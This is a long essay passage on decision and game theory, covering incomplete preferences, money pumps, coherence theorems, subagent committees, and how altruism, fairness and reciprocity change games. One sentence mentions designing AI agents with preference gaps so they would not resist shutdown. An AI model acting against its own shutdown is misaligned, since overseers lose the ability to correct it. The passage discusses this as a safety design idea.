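In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth treats each utility function as a separate agent. His example is someone who prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

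We could give cheese a utility of 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. These numbers fit every preference the person has, and they still would if we switched the values for pepperoni and mushroom, but either version adds a preference between the two that the person doesn't have. Wentworth suggests a committee instead. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and each can veto any change. They approve a swap from cheese to pepperoni, since neither loses by it. But the pepperoni lover vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse.

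A graph shows how many members the committee needs. Each member has an axis, with cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). The person prefers one pizza to another exactly when it is higher on at least one axis and lower on none. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of axes for which this works. Here it is two, because a single axis would have to put pepperoni and mushroom in some order, and the person prefers neither to the other. A complete ranking needs only one axis, so an agent with an ordinary utility function is equivalent to a committee with one member. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, though with infinitely many options it may need infinitely many members.

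Wentworth's larger example is a financial market with a bold trader who likes shares and a cautious one who likes bonds. At the same prices, the market demands more shares if the bold trader has done well in the past, and more bonds if the cautious one has. The trades the market will accept therefore depend on its history, and in general no single utility function describes them. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. Neither trader will ever give wealth away to the other, so the market stays with whichever distribution of wealth it has, just as the committee stays with the pizza it has.

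The same idea can describe a traveler who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as different states, and since no trip leads from one to the other, the traveler needs no preference between them.

### From the title to the money and back

The committee refuses any swap that a member dislikes. An agent who will accept any swap she has no preference against looks easier to exploit. Suppose the chess player holds the title, which comes with a $200 fee.

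1. A trader offers her $1 million in exchange for the title and the fee. She prefers neither, so she may accept.
2. The trader then offers her the title with a fee of only $100 in exchange for the $1 million. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept.

She ends up with the title and $100, although she could have kept the title and $200. Mr. S. lost money because his preferences formed a cycle, but hers contain none.

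Gustafsson concedes that this money pump doesn't force the agent to do anything. She may accept the first swap and refuse the second, in which case the trader has merely bought a title for $1 million. She can also protect herself by refusing the first swap, because it can't lead to anything she prefers to the title and $200 and might lead to something worse.

But Gustafsson then uses this caution against her. Suppose she knows that she will get the following offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

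1. The title with $100.
2. The title with no fee.
3. $1 million.
4. A choice between the title with $200 and $999,900.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she might choose either option. At the third step, if she refuses the $1 million, she might end up with $999,900 and can't get anything she prefers to $1 million, so a cautious player would accept it. The second step is therefore a choice between the title with no fee and $1 million, and she might choose either. At the first step, if she refuses the title with $100, she might end up with the title and no fee, and she can't count on getting anything she prefers to the title with $100. So she takes it, although she could have had the title with $200 by refusing the first three offers.

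This argument does force her, given its premises. One premise is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a slightly smaller fee doesn't settle her choice between the title and the money, some slightly smaller sum of money doesn't settle it either. Another, familiar from the case of Mr. S., is that at each step she should consider only the options still ahead of her.

Much depends on whether the argument works, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Without it, only the argument against cycles of strict preference still stands. Gustafsson also denies that completeness demands too much of a limited mind. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and the player likewise needs only a disposition to reach a ranking when she compares two options. That answers the worry about storage,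 but she has already compared the title and the money and still has no ranking.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argues for the much more general claim that if an agent isn't following dominated strategies, we can view it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. One strategy dominates another if it does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky argues that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this claim.

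One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, Robert's decisions look as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he finds the idea repellent, though very large items can complicate this.

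The same goes for trade-offs between different goals. Suppose Robert also thinks that children's lives count for more than old people's. In one ward he gives up eight old people to save two children, and in another he gives up two children to save four old people. Together, these choices lose four old people and save no additional children.

The example makes a good case for consistent trade-offs within a set of decisions, but a weaker one for completeness. Robert might think any rate between two and five old people for one child is defensible, pick three arbitrarily, and apply it throughout the budget. He would waste no lives, even though he never preferred that rate to the others.

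In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless a utility function can represent its preferences. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey identify which agents expected utility can represent, but they don't concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, although these result from inconsistent probabilities rather than incomplete preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

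That leaves money pumps, which are not theorems but arguments with premises about how an agent plans. The distinction is partly a matter of wording, since an argument from true premises would serve Yudkowsky's purpose just as well as a theorem. The dispute therefore depends on whether the premises are true.

### Never settle for less than you refused

Thornley rejects the premise that only the options still ahead should count. An agent with gaps can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If the player has given up the title with $200, she refuses the title with $100 and keeps the $1 million.

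The policy also protects her against Gustafsson's series of offers. If she reaches the last step, she has already refused $1 million, so she won't choose $999,900 and will take the title with $200. Refusing the $1 million is therefore now safe. At the second step she won't accept the title with no fee, because she has just refused the title with $100. Refusing the first offer will therefore leave her with either $1 million or the title with $200. The title with $200 is better than the title with $100, and $1 million is no worse, so she refuses the first offer.

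An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but at some point he has to take an option he likes less than another available one. The player never has to do this, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. She has no preference between $1 million and the title plus $100, and the policy only decides which of the two she takes.

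Gustafsson objects that the title with $200 is a sunk cost by then. She can no longer have it, so it shouldn't affect her choice between the remaining options. He also holds that if no single choice in a series is irrational, and neither are her beliefs and preferences, then the series can't be irrational either.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested a counterexample to this last principle that fits the player's case. Swapping the title for $1 million makes sense if money has a weight of 0.6, and swapping back for the title with $100 makes sense if money has a weight of 0.4. But no single weight justifies both swaps, because under every weight the title with $200 is better than the title with $100. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the whole series can't guide the player at any moment, since there is no particular moment at which she breaks it. But Thornley's policy does guide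 her at the second swap. Gustafsson can dismiss that policy only by insisting that what the player refused earlier is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

A more practical objection is that the policy relies on memory. Suppose two players each have $1 million, but only one gave up the title with $200 to get it. If a trader offers both players the title with $100, that player has to refuse, but the other may accept. The policy can't protect a player who forgets what she gave up. A player with complete and transitive preferences never pays to end up back where she started, even if she remembers none of her earlier trades.

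Other critics suspect that the policy amounts to forming a preference. Each time the player chooses within a gap, she rules out some later choices, so her preferences might gradually become complete. But the policy allows some choices that complete preferences would rule out. Suppose she swaps the title for $1 million, later swaps back, and then refuses to exchange the title for $1,000,001. The policy allows all three choices because she never takes something she likes less than an option she has turned down. A player with complete preferences could make the first two choices only if she were indifferent between the title and $1 million, and then she would have to prefer $1,000,001 to the title and accept the last exchange.

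### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that its members would do better to close the gaps by agreement. Two people, John and David, have to share a pizza, and these are their utilities:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
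| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a different pizza, chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer it to the one they have. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

So they sign a contract before the offers begin. John gives up his veto on the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

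The contract might still be bad for one of them. If they are offered pepperoni in place of anchovy much more often than anchovy in place of mushroom, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making each promise take effect only with some probability, which they choose so that anchovy is as common as before. Suppose that without the contract David and John get mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent. With it, the figures might be 20, 30 and 50 percent. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2.

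The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. For example, the player prefers $1,000,001 to $1 million but has no preference between the title and either amount. Wentworth and Lorell show that preferences without any such trio already have a utility function. They conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to keep closing those gaps until they become utility maximizers.

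They also conclude that if a market has no representative agent, and so no utility function, its traders are missing out on gains from contracts, and anyone who arranged those contracts could charge for it. This leaves out the cost of writing the contracts and getting people to sign them, which could easily exceed the gain.

Thornley attributes the loss to a short-sighted veto rule, not to the gaps. John and David look at one swap at a time. Suppose instead that they compare whole sequences of swaps, discard any that another dominates, and choose freely among the rest. If they have mushroom and know they can exchange it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they won't keep the mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni. They will make at least the first swap without needing a contract, and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni.

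If the members can't foresee the second swap, they may keep the mushroom and never get the pepperoni. But then they don't know what they are missing, so they have no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the tension in assuming that members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign. They think the example suits cases where a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences in advance. Their argument has some force in those cases, but it doesn't show that an agent who can look ahead will complete its own preferences.

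### When the later offers are uncertain

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Suppose John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy, with only an even chance of a later offer of pepperoni. If they swap, they will end up with either anchovy, which they can't compare with mushroom, or pepperoni, which they like more. Refusing might seem foolish, since the swap can't leave them with anything they like less than mushroom.

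Thornley thinks they may refuse, because the general principle behind this thought leads to a cycle. Suppose we require the chess player to prefer any gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse, treating a gap as "not worse". She must then have all of these preferences:

- $1 million over a coin toss between $999,999 and the title with $1.
- That coin toss over the title.
- The title over a coin toss between a slightly less prestigious title and $1,000,001.
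- That coin toss over $1 million.

She is back where she started, and now a trader really can exploit her.

A related dispute concerns gambles that have the same chances of the same prizes. Suppose a coin toss decides what is in two boxes:

| Coin | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | the title and $1 | $1 million |
| Tails | $1 million and $1 | the title |

Each box gives the player an even chance of the title and an even chance of $1 million, and the first adds a dollar either way. But however the coin lands, she won't prefer what is in the first box to what is in the second. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she still may not take the second box, because the first gives her the same chances of better outcomes. The multi-utility model has the same implication. Each of her utility functions gives the first box a higher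 expected utility, so she prefers it, although she has a gap between the prizes themselves.

### Can the gaps last?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a more formal version of Thornley's position. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not worse than any other plan available at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences.

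Petersen also asks how far such a rule completes an agent's preferences in practice. If the agent faces options it didn't know about when it made its plan, its earlier choices can force it to pick one of two options it can't compare. But Petersen proves that this effect is limited when the options fall into separate classes, with every option comparable to the others in its class and to none outside it. In the cases the proof covers, at least as many options always remain open to arbitrary choice as there are classes.

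Wentworth objects that the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start rather than later. Once the agent picks a plan, it behaves like an agent whose complete preferences favor that plan. Petersen's own example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. It arbitrarily sets off toward one of them, and an observer can then tell which one it is heading for.

The two partly answer different questions. Petersen's proof is a good defense against the charge that gaps in preferences are irrational, where it matters that the mule could just as well have gone the other way. But someone who has to deal with the mule after it has set off learns little from hearing that it had no preference.

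The difference matters in practice because Thornley and others want to give artificial agents gaps in their preferences on purpose. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would not give anything up to prevent or hasten shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such designs make agents perform much worse.

### Goals that bargain

The researcher Richard Ngo has recently proposed a committee whose members bargain over how to make decisions instead of vetoing each other's wishes. Ngo starts from a weakness in Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, the agent gives all the cake to Alice, or all of it to Bob, or, with equal weights, is indifferent to who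 gets it. In the last case, the slightest incentive could shift the whole cake from one to the other. They could toss a coin for it, but the loser would then want to back out.

Ngo suggests that the members could agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest, such as "I cut, you choose". In a more complex agent, a betting market among the members might settle what the agent believes, an auction might decide whose plan it follows, and a vote might determine what it values. Ngo calls this coalitional agency and presents it as a hypothesis. No theorem yet shows that bargaining members would arrive at this arrangement.

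The cake example depends on Alice and Bob each valuing every slice equally. If each additional slice were worth less to them, a weighted sum could divide the cake between them. Instead of bargaining, a single player can also more simply count balance between money and reputation as a further goal. Ngo's procedures are more useful when the members can lie about what they want. That is a problem when two people share a cake, but not ordinarily when one person wants both money and a title.

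## How does a game change when players want more than the prize?

In most of the examples so far, the chess player faced fixed probabilities. In a game, the outcome also depends on another player, who is trying to work out what she will do. A new motive in one player can therefore change what both do.

A player's material payoff is the money, points or prizes she gets from the game. Her payoff is her utility for the outcome, counting all her motives, including any concern for the other player. Segal and Sobel (1999) point out in *Tit for Tat* that game theory is about payoffs, so it needs no modification to cover players who want more than material gain. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes a working rule that the game theorist Ken Binmore draws from this, which is that the theorist should put all the motives into the payoffs when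 setting up the game and not change the payoffs afterwards. If he later discovers that the players also care about fairness, he has to start again with a different game.

### Caring about the other player

Suppose the chess player and a colleague each decide whether to share their opening notes, without knowing what the other will do. Sharing counts as cooperating and keeping the notes as defecting. These are the material payoffs, with hers first:

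| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a dominant strategy for two players who care only about money, meaning that each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

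Now suppose each of them adds a share s of the other's material payoff to their own. Her payoffs become:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 + 3s | 5s |
| She defects | 5 | 1 + s |

If he cooperates, she should cooperate too when 3 + 3s is more than 5, which means s is above 2/3. If he defects, she should cooperate when 5s is more than 1 + s, which means s is above 1/4. That gives three cases:

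- **Below 1/4,** defecting is still dominant. A little goodwill changes the numbers but not the choice.
- **Between 1/4 and 2/3,** each does best by doing the opposite of the other.
- **Above 2/3,** cooperating is dominant, and both get 3 in money.

In the middle case, the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In each of these equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. If s is 1/2, the cooperator's payoff is 2.5 and the defector's is 5, so each player would rather be the defector, and their concern for each other doesn't determine which of them will be.

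The two players may also differ. If her s is 0.8 and he cares only about his own money, she cooperates, he defects, and she earns nothing while he earns 5. Cooperating is still her best choice, because it gives her a utility of 4, while defecting would have given her 1.8.

More altruism does not always help. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, describes a game in which two players get $20 each if both choose C and $19 each if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C. But suppose each player weights their own money at 0.45 and the other's at 0.55. Choosing D against C is then worth 0.55 × 40 = 22, more than the 20 from choosing C. Choosing C against D is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18, less than the 19 from choosing D. So both choose D and get $19 each, and their altruism has created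 a prisoner's dilemma.

If both players give exactly equal weight to their own money and the other's, they rank all the outcomes the same way and can't face a prisoner's dilemma over money. But they can still do badly, as in another of Tilley's games, where selfish players are sure to get $9 each, while altruists with equal weights have two equally good equilibria and may not pick the same one.

### When players want to lose

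In a contest, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero. If the chess player wants to lose, perhaps because of a bribe, both players want her opponent to win, and the contest becomes a game of common interest. If her opponent also wants to lose, their wishes conflict again, and each tries to make the other win.

If both players want to lose instead of win, their aims conflict again, but the game is different because its rules suit players who want to win. In chess, each player would try to resign first. *Playing to Lose* (2014) works out what would happen in other sports if players could not forfeit. In soccer, a team that concedes a goal restarts play, so a team trying to lose could pass the ball back into its own net, kick off, and repeat this for a whole half, while its opponents could hardly interfere.

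A 1998 soccer match that Thailand and Indonesia both set out to lose came close to such a contest. They met in the last round of their group in the Tiger Cup, the Southeast Asian championship. The group winner would travel to Hanoi to play Vietnam, the hosts. The runner-up would stay in Ho Chi Minh City and play Singapore, which seemed the easier opponent.

Both teams preferred second place, but they needed different results to get it. Indonesia had six points and Thailand four, so a draw would leave Indonesia first. The 2–2 score near the end therefore suited Thailand but not Indonesia. According to RSSSF's *ASEAN ("Tiger") Cup 1998 (Vietnam)*, a page in a soccer statistics archive, Indonesia then scored a deliberate own goal while Thai players tried to prevent it. We would expect Thailand to defend its opponents' net in a contest where both teams' wishes are reversed.

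Watterson reports in *Playing to lose* that Thailand's deputy prime minister complained that "both teams wanted to be the loser". Soccer's governing body fined both teams. Thailand lost its semifinal to Vietnam, and Indonesia lost to Singapore, which won the tournament.

In a 2014 match between two Indonesian clubs, PSS Sleman beat PSIS Semarang 3–2, and all five goals were own goals (The New Daily, *Five own-goal fiasco exposes football corruption*, 2014). A disciplinary committee decided that both clubs had tried to lose to avoid a particular opponent in the semifinal, and barred them from the playoffs.

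Like the Olympic badminton pairs, these teams still wanted to win the tournament, so a theorist who treats the whole tournament as the game needs no reversal.

### A dislike of being behind

An altruist is always glad when the other player gets more. Many people would help someone poorer but resent someone richer. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, describe such people with two numbers. If she has x dollars and he has y, her utility is

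U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0)

The number a measures how much she dislikes being behind, and b how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no greater than a and lies between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5 and she is ahead, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to him. If b were 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead. They set no upper limit on a. If a is 4 and she is behind, she will give up a dollar to take $1.25 away from him.

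Fehr and Schmidt apply the formula to the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If she accepts, they divide it that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers almost nothing. We can find the smallest share that a responder with a dislike of being behind will accept:

1. Let the sum be 1 and the offer x, where x is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − x, so she is behind by 1 − 2x.
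2. Accepting gives her a utility of x − a(1 − 2x). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which gives her 0.
3. She therefore accepts if x − a(1 − 2x) is above 0. Rearranging gives x(1 + 2a) > a, so the lowest share she will take is a/(1 + 2a), where she is just indifferent.

If a is 1/3, she rejects anything below 20 percent. If a is 0.75, the threshold is 30 percent, and if a is 4, it is about 44 percent. The threshold stays below half however large a is. She also accepts every offer of half or more, because when b is below 1 she values the money more than she dislikes being ahead.

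A proposer whose b is above 0.5 offers half because he prefers to share. One whose b is lower offers exactly the responder's threshold, if he knows it. If he doesn't, he has to weigh the size of his share against the risk of rejection. Suppose some responders care only about money and the rest have a = 1, so they reject anything below a third. A selfish proposer can offer a third and keep two thirds for certain, or offer almost nothing and succeed only with responders who care only about money. He should offer a third if more than a third of responders have a = 1.

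This fits the main pattern in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt review, in which 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two altruists with s = 1/2 each want to do the opposite of the other, while two players who dislike inequality enough want to match each other. If her colleague cooperates, the chess player gets 5 − 5b from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so she cooperates if b is above 0.4. If he defects, she gets −5a from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects however small a is. If both players have b above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

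Sometimes a concern for fairness has no effect on the result. Suppose several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only the highest. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder gets the whole sum whatever the players' values of a and b. No proposer can prevent an unequal outcome by bidding low, because someone else will win instead, so each prefers to bid slightly more and win. In an experiment with nine proposers, run in four countries, bids reached this result after five or six rounds. Such bidding is therefore not evidence that the players don't care about fairness.

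### Returning kindness

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on who gets how much. But people also care how others have treated them. In Segal and Sobel's model, the weight that a player puts on the other's interests depends on what the other does:

payoff = u₁ + w·u₂

u₁ is her selfish utility and u₂ is his. The weight w can be positive when he plays a kind strategy and negative when he plays a mean one.

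Segal and Sobel derive this formula from conditions on how she ranks her own strategies when his is fixed. They assume that her ranking satisfies the independence axiom and other standard conditions. If two of her strategies give both players the same selfish utilities, she is indifferent between them. If they differ only in her selfish utility, she prefers the one that gives her more. Segal and Sobel can then apply Harsanyi's theorem about adding up goals, treating her interests and his as the two goals. The result is a weighted sum for each strategy he might play, and the weight can differ from one of his strategies to another.

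A further axiom makes w higher exactly when she considers his strategy nicer. She might judge niceness by the best or the worst result his strategy allows her. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is nicer by both standards, because it lets her earn 3 or 5 instead of 0 or 1. If w is above 2/3 when he cooperates and below 1/4 when he defects, she matches his choice.

Their most interesting example is a dinner. She brings the main course and a friend brings the wine. These are their selfish utilities, with hers first:

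| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| Pheasant | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

If she considered only her own utility, she would bring pheasant. But she likes red wine, and if he brings it, she might give his utility a weight of 0.6. Beef is then worth 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33 to her and pheasant 32, so she brings beef to reward him. If he brings white, she might give his utility a weight of −0.2. Beef is then worth 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7 to her and pheasant 6, so she brings beef again, this time to punish him.

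Suppose he tosses a coin to choose the wine, and she regards this as neither kind nor mean. The weight is then 0, and she brings pheasant, which is worth 15 on average against 12 for beef. No ordinary payoffs for the four dinners could produce these choices. If beef were the better reply to red and to white, it would also be the better reply to a coin toss between them. So this kind of reciprocity requires more than adding a motive to each outcome, unless we count a dinner chosen by a coin as a different outcome from the same dinner chosen on purpose. (In other models, her payoff depends on what she believes about his intentions, which is a larger departure from the standard theory.)

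### When a preference pays

A responder who rejects unfair offers can earn more than one who cares only about money. If she has a = 0.75 and a selfish proposer knows it, he will offer her $3 out of $10 instead of almost nothing, because she would reject a lower offer. If he doesn't know this and offers her $2, she rejects it and gives up the $2.

A taste for revenge works the same way. Suppose a rival can steal the chess player's opening notes, which would gain him $300 and cost her $300. She can report him, which would cost her $100 in time and him $500 in fines. If she cares only about money, she won't report him, so he steals the notes. If revenge is worth more than $100 to her and he knows it, he leaves the notes alone. But if he underestimates how much she values revenge and steals them, she reports him and loses $400 in total, instead of the $300 she would lose if she cared only about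 money.

Envy can also be an advantage in bargaining. Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, consider two players dividing $100, who get nothing if they can't agree. Each player gives a weight of δ to their own money and 1 − δ to their lead over the other. The model uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division with the highest product of the two payoffs. If both care only about money (δ = 1), each gets $50. If one player has δ = 1 and the other is envious, with δ = ½, the envious player gets $66.67 and the other gets $33.33. If both have δ = ½, they split the money evenly, and fewer divisions are acceptable to both.

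Agreement is impossible only if both players have δ = 0, meaning that they care only about being ahead. Tang and Xu say that it is impossible if even one player has δ = 0. But if one player has δ = 0 and the other has δ = ½, their formula gives $58.33 to the first and $41.67 to the second, and both prefer this to no deal.

If a preference can be profitable, a player might want to acquire it. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, model this in two stages. Each player first adopts a "persona", meaning the preferences she will act on, and shows it to the others. They then play the game with these personas, but judge the result by their original preferences. In one game, each player can keep her wishes or reverse them, so that she tries to get as little as possible. By their original preferences, the results are:

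| | He keeps his | He reverses his |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps hers | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| She reverses hers | 3, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each player does better by reversing their preferences, whatever the other does. A player who tries to do badly makes the worst reply to the other's move, but the personas also change which moves both players make, and in this game that matters more.

Wolpert and colleagues find that players in a prisoner's dilemma can come to cooperate by choosing altruistic personas, but only for some payoffs. When the material payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players with s above 2/3 earn 3 each, but either could earn 5 by staying selfish, leaving the altruist with nothing. The choice of persona is then itself a prisoner's dilemma. When the material payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, a player with s = ½ cooperates with a cooperator (for a utility of 4.5 rather than 4) but defects against a defector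 (3 rather than 2), so a selfish opponent earns only 2. If the opponent also adopts s = ½, they can earn 3 each, although both defecting is still an equilibrium.

They also find that an incentive to cooperate can make players stop cooperating. In the last example, suppose someone pays 1.5 to a player who cooperates while the other defects. With s = ½, she now cooperates even with a defector, because cooperating gives her a utility of 3.5 and defecting gives her 3. Her colleague can earn 4 by staying selfish, so he has no reason to change.

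This requires players to signal their personas honestly. If they could show one persona and act on another, they would go back to playing the original game. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that moods and emotions can serve as personas because they are hard to fake and slow to change. They cite an experiment in which responders rejected low offers far more often when they had little time to decide. That fits their account, though people in a hurry may also make more mistakes.

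A change that looks like an improvement can also do harm. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

For the first player, Bottom is better than Top whatever the second player does. The second player therefore chooses Left, and the first player gets 3 while the second gets 1. Suppose the first player then receives a subsidy of 2 for choosing Top, which raises her payoff from Top to 4 if the second player chooses Left and 0 if the second player chooses Right. Top is now better for her whatever the second player does, so the second player switches to Right, and the first player gets 0 while the second gets 2. The subsidy didn't lower the first player's payoff for any pair of choices, but she ends up with 0 instead of 3 because the second player can now count on her to choose Top. A new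 pleasure in choosing Top, worth 2 to her, would have the same effect.

An extra motive can leave a player worse off only when the players' interests partly coincide. It can't do so in a two-player game that starts as a pure contest, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Each player there has a strategy that guarantees her equilibrium payoff whatever the other does. If the motive raises some of her payoffs and lowers none, that strategy still guarantees at least as much, so she can't end up with less.

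### Is an altruist's dilemma a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) defends the standard view that rational players always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The altruist with s = 0.8 is not a counterexample. The money table may be that of a prisoner's dilemma, but her payoffs make cooperation dominant, so she and her colleague aren't playing one.

Lehtinen explains that Binmore defines payoffs by choices. On this definition, defecting has a higher payoff for a player because she would choose it if she knew what the other player was going to do, so anyone who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma. This can look like a trick that makes the theory true by definition. Lehtinen agrees that a rational player in a real prisoner's dilemma defects, but objects to Binmore's reason. During the game she has to choose a strategy without knowing the other's choice, and she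 can't pick freely among the four outcomes, so her choice can't define her payoffs for all of them. The payoffs have to represent preferences she already has, and defection follows from those preferences together with the assumption that she acts on them.

Lehtinen's version seems better because it allows for players making mistakes. If we know from other evidence that a player ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, and she still cooperates, she has acted against her preferences.

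Players can still face a prisoner's dilemma when their payoffs count every motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. Tilley's altruists are an example.

The essay *Conceptual problems with utility functions* raises a different worry. People use fairness to choose between several possible outcomes of a game, but if the payoffs already include fairness, it is unclear what else they can use. The two altruists with s = ½ have this problem because they have already counted their concern for each other and still don't know who should cooperate. One reader correctly replies that the difficulty comes from strategies that depend on each other, not from utility functions, but the players still need some way to choose.

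Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes that fairness norms evolved to select one of the many efficient equilibria in the repeated game of social life. The two altruists might take turns to cooperate, for example. Such a norm is a convention rather than a taste, so it doesn't have to appear in the payoffs. People may well have both the convention and a taste for fairness, and a responder who rejects $2 in a game she will never play again seems to have the taste.

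### Unknown and unsettled motives

Players can usually find out the prize money more easily than each other's motives. When they are unsure of each other's payoffs, they are playing a game of incomplete information, in which each player assigns probabilities to the payoffs the others might have. The proposer who faced two kinds of responder was playing such a game. In the original prisoner's dilemma, an altruist with s = ½ should cooperate unless she thinks her colleague is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. To estimate that chance, she has to consider how generous he is and how generous he thinks she is.

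Players don't always need to know each other's motives to choose what to do. A player with s below 1/4 defects whatever her colleague's motives are, and the competing proposers bid away the whole prize without knowing how much the others care about fairness.

A player may also be unsure of her own motives. Tang and Xu quote the economist Nick Baigent's 1995 observation that the theory assumes people have already resolved any conflicts among their many concerns into one overall preference. Tang and Xu therefore split a payoff into a "rational" part and a "distortion", such as envy or anger. They use the total to predict what a player will do, and the rational part alone to judge how well off she is.

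That may be a sensible way to judge welfare, but it doesn't address Baigent's point, because the total is still a single payoff with a fixed weight on each part. If a player hasn't resolved the conflict, we can use a range of weights, as in the multi-utility model. Suppose she considers any s from 0.1 to 0.2 reasonable. All of these are below 1/4, so she defects in the original prisoner's dilemma whichever weight she uses. If her range is 0.5 to 0.8, she cooperates with a defector but has no settled reply to a cooperator, so the theory can't predict what she will do against one.

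Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, doubt that cooperative players have fixed preferences before they meet. In their model for groups of artificial agents, one agent's preferences can depend on another's. When two agents choose a car together, one might prefer a convertible to a sedan if the other prefers red to green. The agents also look for choices that avoid failure, for themselves and for the group, rather than the choice with the highest utility. Often several choices pass this test, which leaves room for compromise. But all the equilibrium calculations above assume that each player brings one payoff function to the game and maximizes it, and this model drops that assumption.

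## What if a player cares about others' opinions or about the options refused?

So far, we have treated the chess player's reputation as part of an outcome, like the prize money. That works if each result brings a fixed amount of praise or blame. But what people think of her also depends on what they expected her to do and why they think she did it. She may also care about which options she turned down. Both concerns make the possible outcomes harder to list before we know how she and others will behave.

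### Reputation as a means

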